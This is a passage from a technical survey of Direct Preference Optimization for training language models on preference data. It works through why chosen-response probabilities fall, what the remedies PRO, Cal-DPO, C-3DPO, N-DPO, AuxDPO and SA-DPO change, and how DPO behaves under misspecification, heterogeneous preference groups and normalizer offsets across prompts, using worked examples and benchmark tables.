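### Why both probabilities fall in practice

During DPO training, the probability of the chosen response often falls along with that of the rejected one. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tracked the implicit rewards of a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. Under DPO, the margin between the chosen and rejected responses kept growing, but the implicit reward of the chosen responses dropped below zero, so the model had become less likely than the reference policy to write them.

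The loss allows this fall but does not require it. The optimal policy that training reaches depends on the starting point and on how the model's parameters make a change to one response affect the others. Suppose a model had a separate adjustable score for each response and turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax. A gradient step on a comparison of A and B would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Starting from the reference policy, training would end at probabilities of 0.632, 0.190 and 0.179. The probability of A could not fall below its starting value, because A's score rises relative to both of the others.

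So the chosen response's probability must fall because responses share parameters. A step that makes the rejected response less likely also changes the probabilities of similar responses, often including the chosen one. Guo and colleagues list three explanations from earlier work: similar internal representations of the paired responses, updates that lower the rejected response's probability faster than they raise the chosen one's, and a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an unlikely response moves probability mainly to whatever was already most likely. They add that nothing in the loss reverses the fall. The gradient's weight shrinks as the margin grows, however low the two probabilities are.

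Another derivation of DPO makes the fall look less like an accident. In a version of their paper that calls the method C2-DPO, Asadi and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a sum over the compared responses only:

maximize Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_{y compared} π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

They prove that at any maximizer the implicit rewards of two compared responses differ by the same amount as their rewards, which is the equation behind DPO. The DPO loss therefore fits this objective as well as it fits J. In the example, with β = 1 and only A and B in the penalty, their formula gives probabilities of 0.368, 0.110 and 0.522. Both compared responses lose probability to C, although no response has a higher reward than A. This happens because the penalty has no term for C, so giving C more probability adds nothing to it. The terms for A and B turn negative when their probabilities fall below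 the reference values, so part of the fall reduces the penalty.

### Pairs with a single label

So far we have assumed that the data contain A's and B's wins in their true proportions. If judges compare A and B once and choose A, the recorded preference probability is 1, so the best margin is infinite, and in the limit the best policy gives B zero probability.

The log-ratio of A to B, relative to the reference policy, is h/β, so when h goes to infinity the log-ratio does too, whatever the value of β. This means β no longer keeps the policy close to the reference, which is why Azar and colleagues wanted a bounded log-ratio. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the true preference for A over B is two to one. The intended policy multiplies the reference ratio by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A model trained on one label for A until h = 5 has multiplied it by e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, and the loss is still falling.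 If B wins the one comparison, which it does a third of the time, training favors B to the same extreme.

The minimizer can still be infinite with a few more labels. At two-to-one odds, five judges agree unanimously about 14% of the time, which makes the minimizer infinite. In a larger linked group, a finite minimizer exists only if every way of splitting the group in two leaves each side with at least one win over the other.

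In practice, developers stop training early, so the final margin depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β. Several changes to the loss move its minimum to a finite margin. Conservative DPO treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε, so the best margin is log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.3 for ε = 1/11. For a pair with one label, IPO's squared loss is lowest when the log-ratio is 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, the log-ratio is 5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 148. Each method uses a single target for all pairs, regardless of how much better the winner was.

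Reward distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a different target for each pair. Developers first fit a reward model, whose scores draw on comparisons from many prompts, and then train the policy with the loss

( h − ( s_w − s_l ) )²,

where s_w and s_l are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The minimum is at a margin equal to the difference in scores. This recovers the correct ratio if the scores are accurate, although a reward model trained too long on single labels can itself become overconfident. Since the loss still depends only on the margin, it leaves the same free constants as DPO. Developers could remove some of them by scoring further responses that no judge has seen, as far as they trust the reward model there.

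### Restoring the full regularizer

Guo and colleagues trace the free constants to one part of the DPO loss. For a pair with preference probability p, the expected loss splits as

ℓ(h) = −(p − 1/2)·h + KL( 1/2 ‖ σ(h) ) + log 2,

where the KL divergence is between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(h). Averaged over pairs, the first part becomes a separate signal for each response: it pushes up responses that win more than half their comparisons and pushes down the others. The second part is a regularizer that pulls all implicit rewards toward each other. It contains no labels, so developers can compute it for responses that nobody compared. Ordinary DPO computes it only on labeled pairs, which is why the constants stay free.

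Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) extends the regularizer to all responses. At the optimum, if one exists, all unlabeled responses provably have the same ratio C of new to reference probability. Labeled responses that did better than average have ratios above C, and those that did worse have ratios below it. An optimum always exists if the regularizer's weight α is large enough.

Computing the full regularizer would require a sum over all possible text. PRO avoids this by merging the unlabeled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total of the labeled ones. This needs no extra sampling and leaves the optimal probabilities of the labeled responses unchanged. It also determines the total probability of the unlabeled responses, but not how that total is divided among them. For long text, the labeled responses usually have a tiny share of the total probability,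 so C is close to 1 and chosen responses become more probable than they were under the reference model.

For pairwise data, one setting of PRO is equivalent to DPO with extra comparisons, in which every pair that includes an unlabeled response counts as a tie. These ties link all the groups. They also penalize large margins, so a pair with one label has a finite optimum. But they are assumptions about unmeasured rewards. In the example, with half of the regularizer's weight on A and B, the result is 0.566, 0.243 and 0.191 for A, B and C. The ratio of A to B is 2.33 instead of 3.33, because the ties with C bring A and B closer together.

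Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH, a set of 170,000 comparisons of dialogue responses. Under DPO the responses became much longer and their win rate fell as training went on, while PRO kept both steady. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and took each method's best result over a range of β:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
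|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.69 | 4.29 | 4.87 | 2.40 | 51.54 |
| DPO | 18.36 | 19.80 | 5.52 | 19.22 | 61.77 |
| PRO, pairwise | 20.21 | 19.56 | 6.06 | 29.02 | 61.26 |

The largest gain is on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. PRO and DPO are about equal on raw win rate and on ARC, a set of science questions.

PRO also works with responses that judges rate one at a time as good or bad, but its win rate on such data can depend heavily on α. After the researchers discarded 99% of the good responses, PRO's win rate was 5.57% with α = 2.5 and 57.21% with α = 17.5. With the full dataset, it was 53.37%.

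### Holding the pair's total in place

Im and colleagues take a more direct route in their 2026 paper on normalized rewards. They add a penalty that is zero when the chosen and rejected responses together have as much probability as they had under the reference policy:

λ ( log [ ( π(y_w) + π(y_l) ) / ( π_ref(y_w) + π_ref(y_l) ) ] )².

For a single pair, this supplies the missing equation. In the example, A and B keep their total probability of 0.8, so the result is 0.615 for A, 0.185 for B and 0.200 for C. The ratio of A to B is right, but C keeps its reference probability, while π* lowers it to 0.133.

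The version that Im and colleagues train, N-DPO, replaces each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, in both the penalty and the DPO term. Without this change, small per-token differences would overwhelm the penalty in long responses. As a result, N-DPO does not literally conserve probability, and when responses differ in length, its margin is no longer a difference of the implicit rewards in DPO's derivation.

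They trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, N-DPO | Test change, DPO | Test change, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.72 | 24.97 | −3.25 | +3.04 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.66 | 25.48 | −2.80 | −0.98 |
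| OLMo-7B-SFT | 8.96 | 9.88 | −1.58 | +0.72 |

Llama's win rate rose by about 15%, not "over 20%" as the paper's text says. Adding the penalty to SimPO lowered Llama's win rate from 26.74 to 25.54 but improved its test scores. On OLMo, it raised the win rate from 5.15 to 8.70 but worsened the average test change from −0.73 to −4.81.

Asadi and colleagues propose a family of constraints of the same kind, which keep the sum φ(π(y_w)) + φ(π(y_l)) at its reference value for some increasing or decreasing function φ. Together with a positive margin, such a constraint makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. With φ(x) = x, the pair's total probability is fixed, so the chosen response can gain at most the probability the rejected one had. If the rejected response was far less likely to begin with, the chosen one's probability barely changes. With φ(x) = log x, the two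 implicit rewards must sum to zero, so they equal plus and minus half the margin. In the example, this gives probabilities of 0.707, 0.212 and 0.081.

The method adds the squared or absolute violation of the constraint to the DPO loss with a weight of 0.0002, which discourages a joint fall without ruling it out. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with those of a DPO model on 200 held-out prompts. The logarithmic versions did better than the versions that conserve probability, and also scored higher than DPO and Cal-DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. The advantage over DPO held for a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model. On Reddit summaries, with the older GPT-J model, the improvement appeared at higher sampling temperatures.

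### Fixing the scale of the reward

Cal-DPO gives each implicit reward a numerical target. Write u_w and u_l for the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is

−log σ( u_w − u_l ) + ( u_w − 1/(2β) )² + ( u_l + 1/(2β) )².

The squared terms substitute for a regression of each log-ratio on the true reward divided by β. They use a reward of 1/2 for a chosen response and −1/2 for a rejected one. This stops the two log-ratios from falling together and keeps them finite when a pair has only one label.

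Xiao and colleagues argue that with enough data and model capacity, Cal-DPO converges to the same policy as RLHF. This is true only if Z(x) = 1, because the regression target r/β leaves out log Z(x). In the full three-response example, with the true rewards as targets, the mean squared error under the reference policy is (log Z)² = 0.164 at π*. A nearby policy lowers it to 0.152, so π* does not minimize the error even with perfect data. Subtracting log Z from the rewards would fix this, but the fixed targets of 1/2 and −1/2 do not, in general, make that correction. With comparisons of A and B alone and β = 1, the Cal-DPO loss is smallest when the three responses have probabilities 0.611, 0.245 and 0.143, which gives a ratio of A to B of 2.49.

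Cal-DPO still outperformed DPO in the experiments. On the Zephyr model trained with UltraFeedback, DPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 28.13% to 21.76%, whereas Cal-DPO raised it to 34.87%. The IFEval score rose from 3.21 to 10.49 with DPO and to 21.72 with Cal-DPO. With Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, GPT-4 preferred the Cal-DPO model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 64.61% of the time, compared with 59.35% for the DPO model's answers. On movie reviews with GPT-2 Large, the average reward was 0.645 for Cal-DPO, 0.617 for DPO and 0.626 for PPO.

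### Which policy each remedy selects

The table shows where each loss ends up in the example when judges compare only A and B, with β = 1 and labels in their true proportions. The row for conserved probability covers C-3DPO with φ(x) = x and the penalty of Im and colleagues before the change to per-token means. The constraint holds exactly in both C-3DPO rows.

| Policy | A | B | C | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
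| Intended policy π* | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.405 |
| DPO, separate scores | 0.632 | 0.190 | 0.179 | 0.397 |
| PRO, half the weight on A and B | 0.566 | 0.243 | 0.191 | 0.382 |
| Conserved probability | 0.615 | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.388 |
| C-3DPO, logarithmic | 0.707 | 0.212 | 0.081 | 0.392 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.611 | 0.245 | 0.143 | 0.398 |

All of them score higher than the reference policy's 0.347, but none is π*. No method could reliably find π* from these data, because π* depends on the reward of C. If that reward were 3 instead of 0, π* would be 0.188, 0.056 and 0.756, while the probabilities in every other row would stay the same. The policy that conserves the pair's probability would then score 0.99, barely above the reference policy's 0.95 and far below the maximum of 1.67. In that case both compared responses should lose probability, so a remedy that prevents this would do harm.

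The remedies also differ when the comparisons link all the responses, so that DPO recovers π* without a remedy. PRO's loss can then reduce to DPO's, with α = 1 and the regularizer averaged over the same responses as the data. The other remedies still pull the policy away from π*. In the example, π* raises the total probability of A and B from 0.8 to 0.867, and a penalty on changes in that total works against this increase.

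The remedies restore a definite answer close to the reference policy, and their better benchmark scores are evidence that this is a good default for the models tested. The scores are weaker evidence that a falling chosen response is harmful in itself. Im and colleagues also tried adding ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses, which directly raises their probability. On Llama, this cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 4.12%, from 18.84% for the untrained model. They also found that the fall under DPO is concentrated in a few tokens. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop within a response was typically about 10, so a response can lose most of its probability while the model behaves much the same at nearly every token. Asadi and colleagues observed that the best models usually raised the probability of some responses outside the data. Mathematics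 may be an exception, since Xiao and colleagues point out that the chosen response there is often the correct solution, which leaves less room for unseen alternatives to improve on it.

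## Bias from limited models and from a wrong preference model

DPO can fail to reach π* even with unlimited labels on comparisons that link all of a prompt's responses to one another. Either the model cannot represent π*, or the judges' preferences do not fit any Bradley-Terry reward. In both cases, the policy that minimizes the loss fits some pairs less well in order to fit others better. The normalizer does not cause this error, because it cancels exactly.

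### DPO as a weighted projection

Since the excess DPO loss on a pair is the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing

Σ n(y, y′) · KL( p(y, y′) ‖ σ( h(y, y′) ) ),

where the sum runs over pairs and n(y, y′) is the number of times judges compare y with y′. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, interpret this as a projection. Every policy in the model class has an implicit reward function. Together these functions form a surface in the space of all reward functions, and the surface has far fewer dimensions than the space because a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. DPO picks the point on the surface whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, giving more weight to frequent pairs. The weights matter only if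 the surface does not contain the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

Their counterexample has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy and a model with a single parameter θ. The model's probabilities for the responses are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can raise y₁ relative to y₃ only by lowering y₂. Each margin should equal the difference in rewards. The margin of y₁ over y₃ is βθ and should be 1, that of y₂ over y₃ is −βθ and should be 2, and that of y₁ over y₂ is 2βθ and should be −1. These conditions require βθ to be 1, −2 and −1/2, so no θ satisfies them all.

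Comparisons of y₁ with y₃ push θ up, while the other two pairs push it down. If the other two pairs are equally common, θ becomes positive once comparisons of y₁ with y₃ exceed about 65% of the data. The best response then loses probability and the second-best gains it. The table shows results for β = 1, including those for AuxDPO, the correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose.

| Policy | y₁ (reward 2) | y₂ (reward 3) | y₃ (reward 1) | Average reward | J |
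|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between y₁ and y₃ | 0.541 | 0.162 | 0.296 | 1.866 | 1.755 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.167 | 2.109 |
| AuxDPO | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 2.199 | 2.121 |
| Best policy in the class | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.418 | 2.154 |
| Intended policy π* | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 2.575 | 2.309 |

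In the second row, training on correct and unlimited preference data gives a policy with a lower average reward than the untrained reference policy. RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the average reward in this way. The reference policy belongs to the class and has J = 2, so the best policy in the class has J of at least 2, and its average reward is at least as high as its J. So although DPO and RLHF share an optimum when the policy is unrestricted, they can differ when the model is limited. Poor coverage does not explain the failure, since the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third and judges compare all three pairs. If judges compare the pairs equally often, the reversal disappears, but DPO still falls short of the best policy in the class.

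### How AuxDPO changes the fit

AuxDPO is based on the observation that some parts of the reward do not affect RLHF's solution. When β is large and the policy stays near the reference, the solution depends on the reward only through the average of r(y)·∇log π(y) over responses from the reference policy. Adding a term δ(y) to the reward therefore does not change this solution if the average of δ(y)·∇log π(y) is zero. DPO still adjusts θ to fit such terms, which distorts θ. AuxDPO adds an adjustable δ(y) to each implicit reward, subject to that condition, and trains δ and θ together.

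In the example, the gradients of log π at θ = 0 are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires δ to be equal for y₁ and y₂. The rewards then split in only one way:

(2, 3, 1) = −½ · (1, −1, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1).

This gives βθ = −1/2 regardless of how often judges compare each pair. The best value in the class at β = 1 is about −1, and AuxDPO misses it because its derivation assumes a large β.

For language models, AuxDPO departs from the theory by training two extra numbers per comparison, the entries of δ, and adding a penalty when they violate the condition on the dataset. A model usually has many more parameters than the dataset has responses, and if the responses' gradients are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly, which would make AuxDPO identical to DPO. In that case, any difference between the two methods comes from the small violations that the penalty allows.

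AuxDPO did much better than DPO in experiments by Gopalan and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained it on part of MMLU-Pro instead, the scores were 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. In a separate test of whether three models scored good answers above bad ones, AuxDPO improved accuracy most in 11 of 12 settings. These results are better evidence that AuxDPO works than that the explanation for it is correct, because the extra numbers might also help by compensating for mislabeled comparisons.

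### A guarantee relative to the best model in the class

Wills and colleagues bound a predictor's drop in accuracy using the gap between its logistic loss and the lowest that any function can reach. For a limited model, a more useful guarantee would be that if its loss is close to the lowest in its class, its ranking error is also close to the lowest in the class. Learning theorists call such a guarantee an H-consistency bound, where H stands for the class. Mohri and Zhong prove that for some classes every such bound is vacuous, meaning it allows an error rate of 100% however small the excess loss.

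Their theorem has three conditions:

- For any ε > 0, there are two different responses to some prompt whose scores differ by less than ε in every model of the class. Near-synonyms are the natural candidates.
- For any given pair, some model in the class orders it correctly.
- The class contains a model that gives every response the same score. In DPO this is the reference policy, whose implicit rewards are all zero.

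The proof uses only one pair of responses. Suppose judges always prefer y₂ to y₁, and the two scores differ by at most ε = 0.01 in every model in the class. The best model makes no errors, but its logistic loss is at least log(1 + e^(−0.01)) = 0.688. The reference policy has a loss of log 2 = 0.693. It scores the two responses equally, and the proof counts a tie as choosing y₁, so its error rate is 100%. An excess loss of only 0.005 can therefore accompany the largest possible excess error. As ε shrinks to zero, the excess loss does too, while the error rate stays at 100%. The argument doesn't depend on the tie rule, because a model that scores y₁ slightly higher has almost the same loss.

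This is consistent with the bound of Wills and colleagues because the two results use different baselines. An unrestricted function could have an infinite margin on this pair and a loss of zero. Against that baseline, the reference policy's excess loss is 0.693, and their bound then allows any error rate. Developers can observe only the baseline set by the model's own class. A training loss that has stopped falling suggests that the model is near the best in that class, but it doesn't show how close the class comes to the best of all functions. A flat training curve therefore doesn't guarantee that the model ranks responses correctly.

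Mohri and Zhong argue that language models satisfy the first condition because they are continuous. But the condition has to hold for all models in the class at once, and continuity of each model does not guarantee that. If scores can be scaled up without limit, a scaled copy of any model that separates a pair can separate it by any margin. Mohri and Zhong also show that DPO's loss is consistent for such classes when the set of comparisons is finite, the labels never conflict and some model can order every pair correctly. The negative result therefore concerns models whose scores are limited, for example by regularization or small updates, and pairs that these models barely distinguish, such as near-synonyms, where mistakes often matter little.

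### Margins and SA-DPO

One remedy is to require a minimum margin γ. If every model in the class separates every pair by at least γ, and some models reach exactly γ in each direction, the excess ranking error is at most the excess logistic loss divided by γ. No continuous model can meet this requirement if its preference between two responses reverses as the prompt varies continuously, because the margin must pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin into the loss, which becomes −log σ(h − γ). A wrongly ordered pair then has a loss of at least log(1 + e^γ), so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by log(1 + e^γ).

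The new bound has an additional term for how badly the model class misses the required margin, so the margin helps only where the model can reach it. In the example with one pair and γ = 2, this term is about 0.996, and the bound still permits almost any error rate.

Enforcing a target margin γ also moves the population minimizer. For p = 2/3, setting γ = 1 raises the optimal margin from 0.69 to 1.20. At β = 1, the odds between the two responses become 3.3 times the reference odds instead of twice. As a result, a loss that would have recovered π* no longer does so when judges disagree.

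Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO) sets the margin γ separately for each pair, in proportion to how different the two responses are. One measure of difference is one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning. Responses that mean nearly the same thing then need only a small margin. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SA-DPO's answers beat DPO's 58.5% of the time, according to an automatic judge. On pairs with clearly different responses, ranking accuracy was 0.774 for DPO, 0.787 for SimPO, which uses a fixed margin, and 0.798 for SA-DPO. The gap was wider for Llama-3-8B on the most ambiguous fifth of UltraFeedback pairs, where DPO scored 0.590, SimPO 0.650 and SA-DPO 0.700.

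Mohri and Zhong also report that the DPO model met its target margin on 58.0% of test pairs, the SimPO model on 63.0% and the SA-DPO model on 72.3%. This comparison is less informative if each method had its own target, since SA-DPO's target is lower for similar responses.

Another test is hard to reconcile with the theory. On 100 pairs of near-identical responses, DPO stopped at a loss of 0.17 and a margin of about 1.7, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 and a margin of about 6.3. SA-DPO separated the responses more strongly than DPO, although it was designed to require less separation between them. Its loss function is also almost the same as DPO's for such pairs, unless the margin's scale is very large.

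### Preferences that fit no reward

A larger model can shrink the errors described so far, but not those that arise because the preferences themselves are inconsistent with any reward. Wills and colleagues measure this inconsistency with the curl of three responses. If f(y, y′) is the log-odds that judges prefer y to y′, the curl is

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁).

The triangle-curl I is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the distribution used to sample responses for comparison. It is zero exactly when the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry reward.

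To see what it costs, take the reward that best fits the log-odds in the least-squares sense. It gives each response its average log-odds against a random opponent, and its mean squared error is I/3. Since the second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, an error of d in the margin adds at most d²/8 to the loss. This leads to the upper bound

excess loss ≤ D/8 + I/24,

where D is the mean squared distance from the best-fitting reward differences to the closest ones the model class can produce. For suitable neural networks, Wills and colleagues prove that D approaches zero as the network grows, while I/24 stays the same. They also prove a lower bound of δ²I/6, provided that all true and predicted probabilities are between δ and 1 − δ.

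The table applies the bounds to two cases with three equally common responses and an unrestricted policy. In the first, preferences form a cycle in which each response beats the next one two-thirds of the time. In the second, the responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the preference probability is the normal distribution function of the reward difference. A function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities is called a link, and this one is the probit link. Judges prefer the first response to the second, and the second to the third, 84.1% of the time, and the first to the third 97.7% of the time. The log-odds are 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76, so the curl is −0.42 even though the ordering is consistent.

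| Preferences | Curl | Lower bound | Smallest excess loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 2.08 | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Probit, rewards 2, 1, 0 | −0.42 | 0.000003 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 |

The upper bound is almost exact for the cycle, where DPO can do no better than keep the reference policy. For the probit link, the bounds are far apart because some probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

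A small excess loss can come with a large change in the policy. In the probit case, DPO's best margin is 1.73 per unit of reward. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO gives the three responses probabilities of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03, while π* for the true rewards gives them 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The effect is the same as reducing β from 1 to 0.58.

### Unknown link functions

A different β would correct the error in the probit example because the rewards are evenly spaced. With rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the fitted margins are 3.88 and 1.69. Their ratio is 2.30 instead of 2, and changing β does not alter it.

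*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* addresses this by assuming only that the link is nondecreasing. If the model class contains π*, each preference probability depends on the two responses only through the difference between their log-ratios under π*. Econometricians call this a single-index model, with that difference as the index. The unknown link absorbs β, so the data determine the index only up to scale. The method sets the scale by fixing the allowed KL divergence from the reference policy and adjusting β to meet it.

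With three or more responses and sufficiently varied comparisons, the index is determined up to a positive constant multiple, because it must add up along chains of responses and no other increasing transformation preserves this. In the probit example, applying the inverse normal distribution function to the three probabilities gives 1, 1 and 2, which add up correctly, while the log-odds do not. No increasing link can produce cyclic preferences from a reward.

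The paper develops three learning methods:

- PSPO alternates between fitting an increasing link to the current policy and improving the policy under that link.
- OSPO estimates the preference probability at each value of the index by averaging nearby labels. Errors in this estimate have only a second-order effect on the policy.
- RSPO compares pairs with other pairs, so that comparisons y₁ won tend to have a higher index than those it lost. In practice it replaces this ranking objective with a logistic loss.

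The experiments simulated preferences from known rewards, using a link function that moved gradually away from the logistic. In a small synthetic problem with 1,000 comparisons, repeated 1,000 times, all the methods did well under the logistic link. As the link changed, the average rewards of DPO and RSPO fell, though RSPO's fell less while the change was small. PSPO changed little but did less well overall, and OSPO did best throughout. A test with Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar pattern, but it had only four runs. RSPO was the most stable of the new methods in that test.

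These methods correct for a wrong link function, but not for a model class that excludes π*. In that case, each method approaches its own best-fitting index, and the paper proves no bound on the distance from the resulting policy to π*.

### Groups with different rewards

Using a single link function for everyone is a strong assumption. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) considers a population of groups, each with its own reward function. Even if each group follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the mixture generally does not.

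They target the KL-regularized policy for the average reward across people. They argue for averaging because preferences determine each group's reward only up to a constant. A rule such as maximizing the reward of the worst-off group can change its ranking when a constant is added to one group's rewards. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem, and weighting each person equally is the natural choice.

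DPO ranks responses by their win rates against other responses from the dataset. In voting theory, this win rate is called the Borda count. An unrestricted policy that minimizes the loss predicts each response's overall win rate correctly. The predicted win rate rises with the response's implicit reward, so ranking by implicit reward gives the same order as ranking by win rate.

In one of their examples, three equally large groups rate summaries by length, and opponents are equally common.

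| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, yet it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. Groups A and C mildly prefer it to the short summary, and together they outweigh group B's strong preference for the short one. Since the short and long summaries are tied, these probabilities fit a Bradley-Terry model with a reward of 0.013 for the medium summary and 0 for the other two. The triangle-curl is therefore zero. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO gives the medium summary a probability of 0.336, while the policy for the average reward gives it 0.264.

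The example also shows why anonymous labels are not enough to determine which summary has the highest average reward. A population in which everyone had rewards of 0, 0.013 and 0 would produce the same labels, but the medium summary would have the highest average reward. No method can tell the two populations apart without information about who gave which label. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any continuous link.

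Like IPO's target, Borda count depends on the opponents in the dataset. In another example with two groups and three responses, raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the first two. Shirali and colleagues examined how common such reversals are by estimating group rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. A different mix of opponents could change the ranking of answers for 306 of these questions, and the top answer for 136. Because they simulated the comparisons from estimated rewards, the figures show that real differences of opinion can cause reversals, but don't measure how often this happens in language-model training.

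DPO's error can be partly corrected if the dataset shows which labels came from the same person. To a first approximation, the error depends on how much the reward difference varies between people. Pairs of labels by the same person reveal this variance, and the corrected loss uses it to adjust the predicted preference probability. In a synthetic test with three groups, the correction moved the policy toward the responses with the highest average reward.

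An exact method is possible if every group labels every comparison. Shirali and colleagues keep only unanimous comparisons and multiply the margin in the DPO loss by the number of groups. For the medium and short summaries, the probability that all three groups prefer the medium one is 0.025, and the probability that all three prefer the short one is 0.069. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is −1, which is three times the average reward difference of −1/3. The method therefore recovers the right margin, but it discards 91% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss of this type that recovers the right policy must ignore comparisons on which groups disagree.

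The researchers tested the method by training Llama-3-8B on dialogue data relabeled by three simulated groups with different preferences about length. The model's implicit rewards agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. The test did not account for the effect of discarding data, because the researchers redrew each comparison's labels until the groups agreed. An alternative that discards less data is to train one reward model per group, average their scores and use the result to relabel the data for DPO.

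### When the reference policy is already good

In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) object to the regularization rather than the preference model. Suppose the reference policy is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under conditions on the labeled responses, that a broad family of losses including DPO and IPO cannot improve the policy where the reference is poor without making it worse where the reference is ideal. These losses depend on the policy only through its ratio to the reference policy, and they apply the same regularization to every prompt. For almost any preference data, moving away from the reference lowers the loss, even on prompts where the reference is ideal.

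Whether this counts as a bias depends on the meaning of "ideal". Suppose a prompt has two responses with reference probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and judges prefer the first two times in three. If the policy is meant to choose each response as often as judges prefer it, these probabilities should not change. With β = 1, DPO moves them to 0.8 and 0.2. These are the probabilities under π*, which is optimal for the KL-regularized objective, so RLHF with the correct reward would do the same. Under that objective, the reference policy is ideal only on prompts where all responses have equal reward, and DPO leaves it unchanged there.

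The same distinction applies to their second criterion, that the optimal policy should approach the ideal policy as regularization weakens and the reference policy as it strengthens. In the example, π* moves away from the judges' proportions as β falls, and at β = 0.1 the odds of the first response are 2,048 to one. Hu and colleagues propose a set of losses, EXPO, that meet their criteria without an implicit reward, and report higher win rates than DPO-based methods on real preference data. DPO's behavior on these prompts follows from the KL-regularized objective itself, so EXPO is best understood as having a different target.

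## Comparisons across different prompts or images

DPO's normalizer cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Some developers instead compare responses to different prompts, or the same response under two different images, so each side has its own normalizer. A loss that omits both normalizers can have a minimizer other than π*, even with an unrestricted model, unlimited labels and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

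### The offset inside the loss

Suppose the compared items are response y₁ to prompt x₁ and response y₂ to prompt x₂, and let h again be the first implicit reward minus the second. At the intended policy, each reward equals the implicit reward plus β log Z for its own prompt, so

r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) = h + c, where c = β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂).

The term c is the normalizer offset. When the first item wins, the exact loss is −log σ(h + c), but methods that drop the offset minimize −log σ(h).

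If judges prefer the first item with probability p, the exact loss is smallest at h = log( p/(1 − p) ) − c. Without the offset, the minimum is at log( p/(1 − p) ), so the target margin is off by c. Dropping the offset also changes the size of the gradient, but not its direction. As Liu and colleagues derive for images, the exact loss weights the gradient of h by σ(−(h + c)), and the uncorrected loss weights it by σ(−h). At the start of training h is zero, so the uncorrected weight is always 0.5, while the exact weight is 0.12 if c = 2 and 0.88 if c = −2.

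β log Z(x) is the highest value of J that any policy can reach at prompt x, so the offset is the difference between the highest values reachable at the two prompts. Dropping it assumes that this maximum is the same for every prompt. If it isn't, the loss counts an advantage of the prompt as an advantage of the response.

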